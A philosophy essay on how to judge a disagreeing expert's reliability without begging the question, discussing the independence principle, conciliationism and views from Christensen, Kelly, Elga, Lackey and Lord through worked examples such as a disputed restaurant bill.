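# Judging the Reliability of Rival Experts Without Begging the Question

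## What it means to call a rival an equal

The epistemology of disagreement is the philosophical study of how people should respond when others who seem just as well placed to know disagree with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), philosophers began to work on it in detail, as a group, only in this century. Much of the field concerns trust. Before deciding how to respond to another expert's dissent, a person has to judge how reliable that expert is, and the most readily available evidence is often the dissent itself.

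Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, mention two equally well-informed economists who disagree about where interest rates are heading. Call them Vera and Paul. Vera expects rates to fall and Paul expects them to rise. Vera knows that Paul has the same training and has studied the same figures, but she might still brush him off like this:

1. Interest rates will fall.
2. Paul thinks they will rise.
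3. So Paul gets this wrong.
4. So Paul is a worse judge of this question than I am, and his opinion gives me no reason to think again.

Line 3 follows from the two lines above it, but line 1 is the claim Vera and Paul disagree about, and Paul can make the same argument with "rise" and "fall" swapped. Vera is begging the question, which means supporting a conclusion with a premise that already assumes it. She has restated her forecast as a verdict on Paul without learning anything about him. If rates have fallen a year from now, both of them can confirm line 1, and Paul's mistake becomes part of his track record, the list of his past answers to questions whose answers are now known.

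Some distrust is fair, though. Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, imagines a listener at a school music contest who is convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and then turns out to be Aksel's father. The listener can discount his opinion because parents tend to overrate their children. That belief about parents could be mistaken, but it doesn't depend on any view of how Kirsten and Aksel played. This makes it an independent ground, meaning evidence about someone's reliability that does not depend on who is right in the dispute. It is less clear how many such grounds remain in a real dispute between experts.

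### Two meanings of "peer"

Philosophers call an intellectual equal an "epistemic peer" and define the term in two ways, which Simpson (2013) compares in *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement*. Under Thomas Kelly's definition, which King (2012) quotes in *Disagreement*, peers on a question know the evidence and arguments equally well and are equals in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Under Adam Elga's definition, which concerns only the likelihood of error, you count someone as a peer if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed.

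Two experts can be equally likely to be right without being equally good at each relevant skill. In King's example, Scott is better at logic and Tim is better at reading instruments. In an investigation that needs both skills, these differences may cancel out, leaving the two equally likely to be right. Comparing general virtues such as intelligence can also mislead. A golfer may have a higher IQ than the caddy, but if the caddy is better at reading short putts, the caddy's judgment about which way the ball will break deserves more trust.

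The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a subtler gap, between thinking a rival is as likely as you to be right and still thinking so if the two of you disagree. Suppose someone is sure that global warming is happening, and thinks that Taylor, who knows the same basic facts, is about equally likely to judge the matter correctly. This person also thinks that if Taylor denied global warming, the chance that Taylor was the one in error would be over 95%. Janice and Danny, by contrast, have done the same maths homework for years. When their answers differed, each was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the other 20%. Danny thinks that the next time they disagree, Janice is as likely to be right as he is.

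Taylor can seem like the speaker's equal overall and still be much more likely to be wrong when they disagree. Suppose the speaker is 99% sure that global warming is real, and sees a 1.9% chance that it is real and Taylor denies it, and a 0.1% chance that it is not real and Taylor denies it. Taylor's overall chance of being right is then 97.2%, which is close to 99%, yet if she does deny it, the odds are 19 to 1 against her. (If their overall chances were exactly equal on a yes-or-no question, the odds in a disagreement would have to be even.) So "about as likely to be right" is a loose test for people who nearly always agree. Danny's evidence is better because it comes from the cases where he and Janice disagreed. The 19 to 1 odds come from the speaker's confidence about the climate, not from Taylor's record.

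How far you should trust a rival depends on how likely they are to be right. An epistemic peer is therefore someone you should consider about as likely as you are to be right on the question, before you take the disagreement into account.

### Evidence about the reasoner

Vera's inflation figures are evidence about interest rates. Paul's dissent bears on rates only indirectly, as evidence about whether Vera has reasoned well about them. In *Disagreement*, an interview with Richard Marshall, David Christensen explains the difference with the example of a pilot in an unpressurised plane. The pilot works out from the instruments that there is enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, then notices that the plane is high enough for a serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs complex thinking while leaving its victims feeling clear-headed. The altitude is evidence about whether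 to trust the calculation, not about how much fuel is in the tank. The pilot can't settle the worry by applying Vera's argument about Paul to their own brain and thinking, "The instruments show enough fuel, and that is what I concluded, so my mind must be working."

Evidence of this sort, which is about how well someone has reasoned rather than about the subject itself, is called higher-order evidence. Christensen admits that it is odd. He thinks he should become less sure of a conclusion he has deduced if a colleague who is better at logic rejects it, even though the colleague's opinion cannot change whether the premises entail the conclusion.

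An expert can have reason to doubt her conclusion without doubting anyone's rationality. Christensen imagines two meteorologists who reach opposite forecasts from the same data, where both forecasts are perfectly reasonable readings of it. If the two have been right equally often in their past disagreements, the one who predicts rain still has a reason to be less confident.

Independence is a rule for handling evidence of this kind. It requires you to leave out your own reasoning for a claim when you judge how reliable another person is on that claim. You can still consider everything else, including the person's training, record, likely biases and whether they have been drinking. Independence rules out Vera's line 1 and permits the listener's point about fathers. Christensen, who has spent years on the principle, says he still has no precise general wording he is happy with.

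Independence only covers how to rate the other person. There are two camps on what to do next. Conciliationism is the view that disagreement with a peer requires you to move towards the peer's opinion or lose confidence in your own. Suppose Vera sets her forecast aside and finds that Paul's record and knowledge match hers. A conciliationist concludes that she should now be much less sure that rates will fall, and Paul much less sure that they will rise, even if one of them read the figures perfectly.

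The steadfast view is that you may sometimes keep your opinion unchanged when a peer disagrees. Its defenders are typically thinking of someone whose original reasoning was good. Simpson quotes Kelly's 2005 statement that dissent threatens a belief only if the dissenters have good reasons that the believer has failed to appreciate. On that view, if Vera read the figures correctly and Paul didn't, she may keep her opinion. Kelly later conceded that a peer's opinion deserves some weight even then.

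There is no sharp line between the camps, and Feldman and Warfield report that nobody in their collection of essays defends ignoring peers in every case. Christensen, himself a conciliationist, thinks the positions divide over whether you may dismiss someone's disagreement based on the reasoning that first led you to your opinion. Conciliationists tend to say you may not, while defenders of the steadfast view tend to say you may, at least when that reasoning was sound.

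### Sextus and the missing judge

Sextus Empiricus posed a much harsher version of the problem in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. He probably lived in the second or third century CE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), and he belonged to the Pyrrhonian sceptics, who cultivated the skill of opposing any argument with an equally strong one.

Sextus asks anyone who thinks a dispute can be settled what would settle it. The disputants need a criterion, a standard for deciding what to believe, and an opponent can challenge whichever one they choose. They can defend it with another standard, which needs its own defence, and so on without end. They can defend it by appealing to the thing it was supposed to settle, which is circular. Or they can simply assume it, but then their opponents have just as much right to assume the opposite, as Paul does in his mirror-image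 version of Vera's argument.

Sextus argues that people make no better judges than standards do. Asked whom to believe, a Platonist will name Plato and an Epicurean will name Epicurus. Sextus calls it childish to go with the majority, since nobody can ask all of humanity. Philosophers who offer to judge are already parties to the dispute, and so, in Mary Mills Patrick's translation in *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*, "they beg the question before they begin the judgment". An outsider can't settle the dispute either, because the philosophers would reject an uneducated man as untrustworthy, and an educated one has already taken a side. Sextus concludes that we should suspend judgment about how things really are and live by appearances, customs and the skills of our trades.

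The independence principle requires much less than this. Vera has to set aside her reasoning about interest rates, but she can still trust the rest of her mind, including her ability to read Paul's past forecasts and count how many were right. Christensen accepts that people have to judge their own cases, since they have only their own thinking to use. The principle is meant to let them do so without simply deciding in their own favour. It works when the doubt is local. Christensen also considers someone with excellent evidence of having taken a drug that makes people wildly wrong about everything, including how to correct for the drug. On what that person should believe, he says, "It beats me." He adds that local and total doubt lie on a spectrum, which is one of the main obstacles to stating the principle exactly.

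### How often are rivals known to be equals?

Nathan King argues that the debate may rest on a situation that hardly ever occurs. Two people are in what he calls an acknowledged peer disagreement only if they really disagree, have the same evidence, are equally good at responding to it, and have good reason to think that these three conditions hold.

It is hard for two people to have the same evidence. King describes two veteran metaphysicians, Mike and Keith, who have similar training and have argued with each other for years at conferences and by letter, yet know only most of the same arguments. For an example of two people who know all the same arguments, King has to invent a pair, loosely modelled on the philosophers Peter van Inwagen and David Lewis, who read the same books, attend the same conferences and keep matching logs of the hours they spend thinking about free will. He doubts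 that many people do this. Even this pair would have different evidence if intuitions count as evidence, because describing an intuition to someone doesn't give them the intuition.

Equal skill is hard to establish too. The most direct way would be to compare track records, but King notes that these are often hard to obtain. He makes an exception for simple matters, such as the rules of tic-tac-toe, and for beginners who know very little.

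King replies to the objection that his standard is too strict by arguing that a looser one would defeat its own purpose. Two detectives, Holmes and Mason, share all their evidence except one clue, which proves the defendant guilty and which only Holmes has. Under a loose enough standard they are peers, but Holmes has no reason to waver when Mason disagrees. King seems right about Holmes, but his result depends partly on how he defines a peer. If a peer is someone about as likely to be right, two people can be peers with quite different evidence, as long as neither set is the better guide. Scarce track records are a harder problem to avoid, because they also make it difficult to show that two people are about equally likely to be right.

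Vera cannot ignore Paul just because he is probably not her exact equal, since he may be the better forecaster. Simpson gives the example of two friends who disagree about socialised healthcare. Each can be fairly certain that they differ in what they have read and in what they are good at, but neither can tell whom the differences favour. Simpson argues that before either friend can treat the other as less reliable, they need a positive and independent reason to think that the other is worse placed. King himself warns against treating the rarity of peers as permission to dismiss disagreement. He suggests that sceptics would do better with a different principle, that it is irrational to keep a belief that someone else denies if you have no reason to think yourself more likely to be right. He leaves open whether that reason must be independent of the dispute.

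Simpson and Christensen differ over what to do when the independent evidence is thin. Simpson holds that, if conciliationism is correct, a person who cannot find a fair way to compare the two sides should move towards the middle. Christensen's version demands less. It requires people to lose confidence only to the extent that they have strong independent reason to respect the other side, so merely lacking a reason to think less of that side isn't enough. Neither account treats a lack of evidence about Paul as evidence against him.

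### Disputants and onlookers

Vera is a disputant, meaning she has her own answer to the question and her own reasons for it. An onlooker has neither, like a homebuyer who has heard both economists and must choose between a fixed and a variable mortgage with no idea which way rates will go. Independence requires nothing of the homebuyer, who has no reasoning about interest rates to leave out and can't use line 1 of Vera's argument. But the homebuyer's ignorance is also a disadvantage. Vera can at least go back over the figures and look for her own mistake, while the homebuyer may be unable to tell a good argument about inflation from a bad one and has to rely almost entirely on independent grounds.

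The disputant can therefore use the onlooker as a check. Someone who arrived at the music contest after the last performance could still use the news that one of the two critics is Aksel's father, but could do nothing with "he's wrong, because Kirsten was better". If a reason for distrusting a rival would move only people who already share your answer, it probably depends on that answer. The check is rough, since an onlooker may also miss a good reason for lack of training, which is half of Sextus's complaint about outsiders.

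People who get the training also tend to pick a side. If the homebuyer spends a month reading about monetary policy and comes to agree with Vera, Paul will start to seem like someone who gets interest rates wrong.

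## Two diners who disagree about a restaurant bill

Unlike Vera and Paul, who must wait a year to learn which of them misjudged interest rates, two people splitting a restaurant bill can settle their disagreement in seconds with a calculator. This is partly why philosophers use them as the standard example of a dispute between equals. The case comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly, and two of them, Ben and Ruth, work out the shares in their heads. Ben becomes highly confident that each share is $43, while Ruth becomes just as confident that it is $45.

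They have done this at many dinners. They have nearly always agreed, and when they haven't, Ruth has been right as often as Ben. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine than the other this evening, and both felt as sure of this sum as usual. Christensen thinks it is clear that Ben should lose confidence in $43. He also thinks, though he finds it slightly less obvious, that Ben should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

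Suppose the bill is $178. With the tip it comes to $213.60, or $42.72 each, which rounds up to $43. Ruth swapped two digits and worked from $187, which gives $44.88 each and rounds up to $45. Ben is right, but he doesn't know Ruth swapped the digits, and as far as he can tell, he might have made a similar slip himself.

### "She is wrong, since it is $43"

Ben might dismiss Ruth as Vera dismissed Paul, by reasoning that the share is $43, so she must have made a mistake. He happens to be right about both, but that gives him no reason to trust her less about this sum.

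Suppose someone had asked Ben, before the bill came, who would more likely be wrong if they got different answers. Given their records, he would have had to say that both were equally likely to be wrong. He also knew that if they disagreed, he would have reasoning that looked convincing, because people who have just finished a sum usually do. Now that they disagree, he has that reasoning, but Christensen can't see how having it could entitle Ben to change his estimate of who is more likely to have made a mistake.

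Christensen grants that Ruth's answer is some evidence that she has made a mistake, but it is also evidence that Ben has. Christensen compares them to two people with year-old watches of the same make, both with good records. One watch shows 4:10 and the other shows 4:20. The disagreement gives each owner evidence that counts equally against both watches, regardless of which one they are wearing.

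If Ben's argument worked against Ruth, it would work against any number of people. Christensen imagines a diner of ordinary ability who gets $43 while 17 expert mental calculators all get $45. The diner could say "it's $43, so they're wrong" about all 17. Christensen says a diner who did that and stayed just as confident would be grossly irrational, even if the answer really was $43.

Independence rules out Ben's argument. Once he leaves out his own calculation, nothing he knows about their records, the wine or how alert they both seem favours either of them. The principle gives the right answer here, apparently for the right reason, though this case can't prove that it holds everywhere.

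### The odds after a disagreement

Suppose Ben and Ruth each get the sum right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Only Ben is right at 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of their dinners, and only Ruth is right at another 4.75%. Both are wrong at 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If they never get the same wrong sum, they disagree at 9.75% of dinners, and Ben is right at 4.75 ÷ 9.75, or about 49%, of those. The second row of the table repeats the calculation with Ruth right only 90% of the time.

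| Given that they disagree | Ben is right | Ruth is right | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is right 95% of the time | 48.7% | 48.7% | 2.6% |
| Ben is right 95% of the time, Ruth 90% | 65.5% | 31.0% | 3.4% |

Before Ruth spoke, Ben could be 95% sure of his answer. That figure is an average over all their dinners, and they agree at most of them. When they disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake. Being very good at sums doesn't help Ben much then if Ruth is just as good. If both were right 99% of the time, his chance of being right in a disagreement would still be just under 50%.

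A small difference in accuracy matters more. If Ben is right with probability *p* and Ruth with probability *q*, the odds in his favour when they disagree are *p*(1 − *q*) to *q*(1 − *p*). If Ben is right 95% of the time and Ruth 90%, the odds are a little over two to one, mainly because Ruth makes twice as many mistakes. Ben should then lean towards $43, but with much less than 95% confidence.

If Ruth had also got $43, Ben could have been more than 99.7% sure. Giving a friend's opinion equal weight therefore can't always mean averaging it with your own. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen imagines someone who is 92% confident of a claim and learns that an equally good friend, who has considered it separately, is 91% confident. The friend has in effect checked the work, so the first person should end up more than 92% confident, even though the average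 is 91.5%.

### What makes the case easy

Christensen stipulates that Ben and Ruth have a long and even record. The record needs to be long because, if each is right 95% of the time, they disagree at only about one dinner in ten, so a hundred dinners would give about ten disagreements. Suppose Ben was right in seven of those and Ruth in three. That is about what we would expect if he is right 95% of the time and she is right 90%, but if they were equally good, he would still do at least that well about 17% of the time.

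They also have a calculator, which both of them trust and which doesn't depend on either one's mental arithmetic. Without it, Ben would have to judge who was right in their past disagreements by redoing the sums in his head, and he would probably conclude that he usually was.

It also helps if their errors are independent. If Ben and Ruth have equal records, the odds between them are even whether or not their errors are linked, because each must be the only one right at the same number of dinners. If their records are unequal, a link can change the odds. Suppose Ruth makes every mistake Ben makes, in the same way, plus a few of her own. Then they disagree only when he is right, and his 66% becomes 100%. Links also affect how much weight a crowd deserves. If the 17 calculators had all copied their answer from one neighbour, they would count as one opinion.

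Few disputes between experts have all these features, and many moral disputes have none, because the parties also disagree about the related questions that might serve as a track record.

### Elga's argument from self-promotion

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a general rule he calls the equal weight view. When you find that someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself beforehand of being right in a disagreement like this one. To estimate that chance, you set aside your reasoning about the question, so the rule also covers questions you settled years ago. You still count whatever you have learned about the circumstances, such as how much coffee each person has had.

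The rule gives even odds for equally reliable diners, but despite its name it doesn't treat everybody as an equal. If Ben knew that he was right 95% of the time and Ruth 90%, then under the rule he should be about 66% sure of $43.

Christensen argues for even odds between equals using the case of two doctors choosing between two diagnoses. One is 65% confident in the first diagnosis and 35% in the second, and the other has the figures reversed. If the first doctor knows that the second is slightly more reliable, the patient would surely want treatment for the second diagnosis. So the first doctor should move more than halfway toward the view of a slightly more reliable colleague. It would be odd, then, to move much less than halfway toward the view of an equally reliable one.

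In his own argument, Elga considers what would happen if people favoured themselves in disagreements. Suppose that Ben and Ruth judge a long series of horse races by eye without learning the official results. Whenever they disagree, Ben is 70% confident that he saw the finish correctly. After a hundred disagreements, he should expect to have been right in about 70 of them. If he treats the races as independent, he should be more than 99.9% sure that he was right in over half. He would conclude that he is a better judge of races than Ruth, although he has only compared his list of winners with hers. Ruth could use the same two lists to conclude that she is the better judge.

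Elga thinks this is absurd even if Ben really is the better judge, because comparing the lists gives Ben no evidence that he is. It is like testing your colour vision by looking at several walls and noting that each one is the colour it looks. Any figure above 50% leads to the same conclusion as 70% if the series is long enough.

### Kelly's reply

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2010) agrees that nobody should favour an opinion just because it is their own. But he rejects Elga's assumption that anyone who denies the equal weight view must favour themselves in every dispute. On Kelly's "total evidence view", how confident you should be depends on both the original evidence and what other people made of it. Together, these will favour you in some disputes and your opponent in others. He argues that someone who recognises what the evidence supports is usually better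 justified in their reading of it than someone who has misread it.

Kelly therefore sees nothing absurd in coming to think, after a series of disagreements, that you are the better judge. He describes a seminar member who seems sensible at the first meeting. Over the following weeks you often disagree with him, and his arguments and his answers to objections look weak to you. Kelly thinks you can reasonably stop regarding him as an equal, provided his arguments really are as weak as they look.

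Kelly also thinks the equal weight view makes reasonable beliefs too easy to get. Suppose the evidence supports only 30% confidence in some claim, but two equals misread it, one ending up 70% confident and the other 90%. If they split the difference, they will both be 80% confident, and Kelly doubts that meeting each other could make this reasonable. Christensen agrees that it couldn't, but replies that his principle only covers how to respond to someone else's opinion, and that two people can do this properly without correcting their earlier mistakes.

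Kelly's answer to Elga works as far as it goes, because Kelly never said that you should be 70% confident in every dispute. But it is much less help to someone deciding how far to trust a rival. Kelly admits that it can be very hard to tell whether your classmate's answers are weak or you are too dogmatic to see their merits. If Ben and Ruth both try to follow the rule "stand firm if you reasoned correctly", both will stand firm. Kelly says that no plausible account of justified belief can guarantee that people will notice their own mistakes. Even if that is true, Ben needs a reason to trust himself over Ruth that he wouldn't also think he had if he had made the mistake. He is like the pilot who may be short of oxygen and has to doubt the fuel calculation even if it is flawless.

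Handling the seminar example doesn't require Kelly's view. Christensen imagines that everyone owns a different almanac. 99% of the almanacs are right about 98% of their claims, and the other 1% are junk, right about only 1%. You bought yours from a very reliable publisher, so you are sure it isn't junk. You know nothing about a stranger's. If the claims are all yes-or-no questions, one disagreement should lower your confidence in your almanac's answer from 98% to about 60%, and there is a 20% chance that the stranger's book is junk. That chance rises to 86% after two disagreements in a row and to over 99% after three, so you can go back to trusting your own book, even about the first question.

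You have downgraded the stranger's almanac because of disagreements alone, without assuming that yours was right about any particular question. You relied on knowing where you bought yours. Elga's argument allows this, since it applies to people with no prior reason to think themselves the better judge. Members of a seminar can reason this way only if they have good independent grounds for trusting their own basic competence more than a stranger's.

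Kelly and Elga largely agree about mental arithmetic. Kelly imagines two people, equally good at arithmetic, adding up ten three-digit numbers read aloud to them. One gets 5,863 and the other 5,883, and neither remembers the individual numbers. He thinks they should give the two totals equal weight, because the totals are all the evidence they have left. But if they went through the written list together and still disagreed, he thinks the one whose reasoning was sound could be fairly confident. Ben and Ruth still have the bill in front of them, so they should stay undecided only until they have redone the sum.

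### A share larger than the bill

Now suppose that Ruth announces $450, though the whole bill with the tip is only $213.60. Christensen thinks that Ben needn't become significantly less confident in his answer of $43, and hardly anyone would disagree. But if you asked Ben why he was dismissing her answer, he would probably say that a share can't be more than the total. That is also his reason for believing that the share isn't $450, so he seems to be doing what Independence forbids.

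Kelly's explanation is that Ben can see the total, which is such strong evidence against $450 that Ruth's opinion counts for almost nothing in comparison.

Jennifer Lackey also thinks that the strength of a person's justification matters. In *A Justificationist View of Disagreement's Epistemic Significance* (2008), she doesn't side with either camp across the board, because she thinks the force of a disagreement varies with the case. According to Besong's *Disagreeing with Confidence*, she holds that you may stand firm if your confidence was very high and well justified and you have what she calls personal information. This is the sort of thing people know about themselves but not about others, such as that they aren't exhausted or suffering side effects from medication. On this account, Ben can dismiss $450 because he has excellent justification for rejecting it and knows he is thinking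 clearly, so the most likely explanation is that something is wrong with Ruth. He can't dismiss $45 in the same way, because one mental sum doesn't justify nearly as much confidence in $43. Lackey concludes that cases of extreme confidence refute Independence.

Christensen points out that high confidence isn't enough to let you stand firm, and gives the example of a lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket's entry in the draw is the sum of three numbers printed on it. Ben, already 99.9999% sure that Ruth's ticket has lost, adds up its numbers in his head and concludes that it has. Then Ruth adds them up and says that she has won. If each of them adds correctly 95% of the time, and a wrong sum has only a one-in-a-million chance of matching the winning number, the odds that she has won are now about even, because a winning ticket and a mistake that produced exactly the winning number were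 both very unlikely.

Christensen argues that Ben can distrust Ruth's answer because of how each of them reached their opinion. Ben compared her $450 with the total, which is much safer than mental division, and Ruth almost certainly hasn't done so. If he had come up with $450 himself, he would have rejected it after the same check. He would have no such reason to distrust her if they had used the same method. Christensen imagines two savants, equally and extremely accurate, who can simply "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime. If they disagree about a number, neither can dismiss the other, however obvious the answer seems.

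Elga considers the circumstances of the disagreement in a similar example, where the answers are $28 and $280. Before doing the sum, you would have expected to be right if your friend's answer struck you as insane. But if she found your answer just as insane, and each of you had been right in half of such disagreements in the past, you would again be equally likely to be right.

The difference in method disappears if Ruth checks her work as well. In a harder version, Ben does the sum on paper, checks it, and repeats it several ways on a calculator he trusts, getting $43 every time. Ruth seems to do the same and announces $45. Many people feel that Ben should still barely lower his confidence in $43, and Christensen largely agrees, drawing on Lackey's idea of personal information to explain why. Two people who have both been this careful almost never reach different answers, so something strange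 must have happened. One of them may be joking, lying or drunk, or only going through the motions of checking. Ben knows that he is sincere and sober, but he is less sure about Ruth.

They had the same knowledge when they did the sum once in their heads, but it was little use then. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that Ben is certain he isn't joking and thinks there is one chance in a thousand that Ruth is. If their mental sums are right 95% of the time, Ben's answer has about a 49% chance of being right and Ruth's about 48%, because a slip is a much more likely explanation for the disagreement than a joke. If careful checking cuts each person's chance of a wrong result to one in a million, a joke becomes by far the most likely explanation, and the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in Ben's favour.

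Ben could have worked all of this out before he saw the bill. His reasoning doesn't rely on the figure of $43, which is why Christensen thinks it doesn't beg the question. Christensen seems right about that, but Ben's reason is available only to him. A third diner who had watched them both would have no reason to trust him over Ruth. If Ruth is also sincere and sober, she can reason the same way about him. Both could then reasonably keep their answers for the moment, and it would be sensible to pass the calculator to someone else.

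Brian Besong argues that Lackey's account lets people stand firm too often. In his example, Keith sees a man who looks exactly like his student Tom hide a book under his coat in the library. Keith calls out Tom's name and the man runs away. Keith's colleague Terence says Tom told him he would be thousands of miles away that day. Terence also says he has heard that Tom has an identical twin. Keith was highly confident, with good reason, and he knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's. On what Besong takes to be the most natural reading of Lackey, that is enough for Keith to keep his belief unchanged, which would be dogmatic.

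Christensen's explanation gives a better result. Keith's personal information can rule out that he was drunk or is lying, but not that he saw the twin, which is an ordinary explanation now that Terence has mentioned it. Knowing that you are sincere and sober helps only if insincerity or drunkenness is a likely explanation of the disagreement. In most disputes between experts it isn't, because the questions are hard enough for honest, sober people to get wrong.

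## The trick question that one expert seems to have missed

Sometimes an honest, sober person gets a question wrong in a way that somebody else could have predicted. Suppose Ben and Ruth, who are equally good at maths, take a multiple-choice test. Question 8 asks how likely it is that at least one of two dice will show a 2. Ben first thinks that each die has a 1 in 6 chance, so the answer is 1/6 + 1/6, or 12/36, which is option C. Then he notices that this counts the double 2 twice, once among the six rolls with a 2 on the first die and once among the six with a 2 on the second. Only 11 of the 36 possible rolls contain a 2, so the answer is 11/36, option A. Ruth tells him she chose C.

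Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving used a dice problem of this kind as a counterexample to Independence. *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* (Christensen 2018) sets out their argument and replies to it. Ben knows that the test sometimes includes decoys, which are wrong answers that look right at first. All three agree that he needn't lose much confidence in A, because he can conclude that Ruth fell for a decoy. But he thinks C is a decoy only because he has worked out the answer. Arsenault and Irving imagine him thinking, "That sucker double-counted 2!" This judgment about Ruth relies on his own reasoning about the disputed question.

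Arsenault and Irving accept that Ben would be begging the question if he dismissed Ruth like this on an ordinary test. They think this case is different because he can explain why a competent person would get the question wrong. At the restaurant he had no idea how Ruth got $45, and his only reason to think she had slipped was his own answer of $43. This time he knows how someone gets 12/36, because he got it himself a minute ago. If Ruth is about as good at maths as he is, she could easily have made the same mistake.

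### Catching a trick and seeming to catch one

Christensen thinks Ben has a better reason to dismiss Ruth's answer, one that doesn't rely on his maths being right. Ben seemed to notice a trick, and Ruth gave the answer he had rejected. In such disagreements, the person who seemed to notice the trick is usually right. Ben could have known this before he saw the question.

For example, suppose half the questions contain a decoy, and Ben and Ruth each fall for 30% of the decoys and see through the other 70%. On the plain questions, each of them gives the obvious answer, which is correct, 98% of the time and imagines a trick the other 2%. Ben then catches a real trick that Ruth misses on 10.5% of all questions (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3), and he imagines a trick while she answers correctly on about 1% (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98). So when Ben thinks he has caught a trick and Ruth gives the obvious answer, he is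 right about 91% of the time, and we can calculate this without using any facts about dice.

To find out which reason entitles Ben to dismiss Ruth's answer, Christensen keeps the dice question but changes the test so that it has as many "double decoys" as ordinary decoys. A double decoy is a correct answer that looks like a trap, so careful people are tempted to reject it. In the past, when Ruth chose an answer that Ben had rejected as a decoy, she was right as often as he was. (If each of them falls for either kind of trap 30% of the time, the odds are 0.7 × 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.7, which is even.) Ben has done the same maths as before and can give the same explanation of Ruth's mistake, but now he clearly isn't entitled to dismiss her answer. This is good evidence that the explanation wasn't what entitled him to dismiss it on the first test.

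Arsenault and Irving note that if Ben wanted to be sure, he would go over the maths again, not check whether he had really seemed to notice a trick. Christensen agrees, but says this is because Ben has no doubt about what he seemed to notice. If Ben repeats the same steps and gets the same result, he gains no new mathematical reason to choose A, but he gains new evidence that he did the maths properly the first time.

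Ben might also naturally tell Ruth that she counted the double 2 twice. Christensen thinks that is fine once Ben has an independent reason to trust his answer over hers. Suppose your almanac gives Barcelona more than 1.6 million people and a friend's gives it fewer. You know that your friend's publisher pays high-school students to gather facts from random Reddit threads. That is a fair reason to trust your own almanac. Independence only restricts how you decide which almanac to trust, so you can then use your almanac's figure to say what your friend's got wrong.

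### When both sides can explain the other's mistake

On the first test, Ruth can't explain Ben's answer in the same way, because she hasn't noticed anything that would make 11/36 a tempting mistake. Christensen describes another test on which she could. The most common error on that test is forgetting to carry a 1, and Ben's and Ruth's answers to one question differ by 10. Each finds a place where forgetting to carry a 1 would produce the other's answer. Since they have also been right equally often in disagreements like this, neither can dismiss the other.

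A good explanation also isn't enough to dismiss the view of someone more reliable. A student who thinks a professional mathematician has counted something twice can be just as specific as Ben, but would still be unwise to ignore the mathematician.

An explanation of Ruth's mistake therefore helps Ben only if he has independent reason to think that people in his position are right more often than people in hers. He can lose that reason if he mentions the double 2 and she replies that she had already thought of it and still gets 12/36, because he can no longer assume she overlooked it. Ben and Ruth can still list all 36 rolls and count. Vera and Paul have no such list for interest rates, and each has probably already heard the other's theory about where they went wrong.

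### Lord's argument

Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues that Independence fails in much more ordinary cases and that no weaker version of it can support conciliationism. He accepts that Independence would lead to conciliationism, as it did for Vera once she had set her forecast aside and found that Paul was her equal. He considers three versions of the principle.

The original version of Independence covers every disagreement, including those with people who know less than you. Suppose you have moved into 10 Maple Street and keep getting letters for Adams, a former tenant. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, has noticed the letters and believes that Adams lives there. You know that only you and your roommate do. Lord calls it absurd that Independence forbids you to discount Priscilla's opinion on the grounds that you know who lives in your own apartment.

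Lord knows there are ways around this, since Independence lets you discount her opinion on the grounds that you have more evidence than she does. But he imagines a referee who stays quiet while you say that you have more evidence, then blows a whistle when you start to say what it is. He argues that if you may cite having the evidence, you may also cite the evidence itself.

Lord's second version applies only to people who share the same evidence, so it doesn't cover Priscilla. But suppose a philosophy professor and a student have read the same passage and disagree about its conclusion. The professor can surely point to the sentence that settles the matter, even though that sentence was the original reason for the professor's reading.

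The third version applies only to peers. Lord admits it has no uncontroversial counterexamples, but he thinks it has lost its justification. Independence was supposed to explain what is wrong with a novice who dismisses experts. The student would be dogmatic to reply, "The passage concludes the opposite, so the professor must be wrong," and a rule about peers can't explain why. Adding a clause about experts wouldn't fix this, because people can also be dogmatic towards those who know less than they do.

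Lord then argues that the third version is false as well. Your roommate Mark has toured the same rooms, signed the same lease and seen the same letters. You had thought he was as good a judge as you of who lives where, but he believes Adams lives with you. Lord thinks you can dismiss his belief because the evidence against it is overwhelming. You don't have to find out whether Mark is drunk, and it wouldn't matter if you learned he was in his right mind.

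Lord concludes that conciliationism may still be true but can't be derived from Independence. He recommends that conciliationists work out when a person's original reasons are strong enough to justify dismissing a peer.

Christensen replies by testing whether the original reasoning is enough to dismiss the other expert when there is no independent ground for doing so. Suppose the two meteorologists have the same data and equally good records, but this time the data really do support rain. The one who predicts rain still can't dismiss the other by pointing out that the data support it. But if citing your evidence is enough to dismiss Priscilla, Christensen doesn't see why it isn't enough here.

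Lord could answer that weather data are much weaker evidence than knowing who lives in your apartment. But two other maths tests described by Christensen suggest that the strength of the evidence isn't all that matters. On the first, the examiners have assigned the right answers to the letters A to E at random. Before Ben reads a question whose option C is 15, he should be 20% confident that C is right. Then he reads "2.5 × (9 − 3)" and becomes almost certain that it is. On the second, he works out the same sum, gets 15, and then learns that someone had given him a drug that makes people get such sums wrong four times out of five while feeling clear-headed. His confidence in his answer should fall to about 20%.

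The sum proves that the answer is 15 in both cases, but this outweighs the 20% figure only on the first test. Independence can explain the difference, because the drug, unlike the random letters, gives Ben a reason not to rely on his own calculation.

Mark's case is harder to judge. If your roommate were sober, sincere and as well informed as you, and still thought that a third person lived in your apartment, the situation would be so strange that it's hard to know how far to trust anyone's intuition about it. Christensen has a similar worry about examples in which a friend insists that 2 + 2 = 5.

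### What has to be set aside

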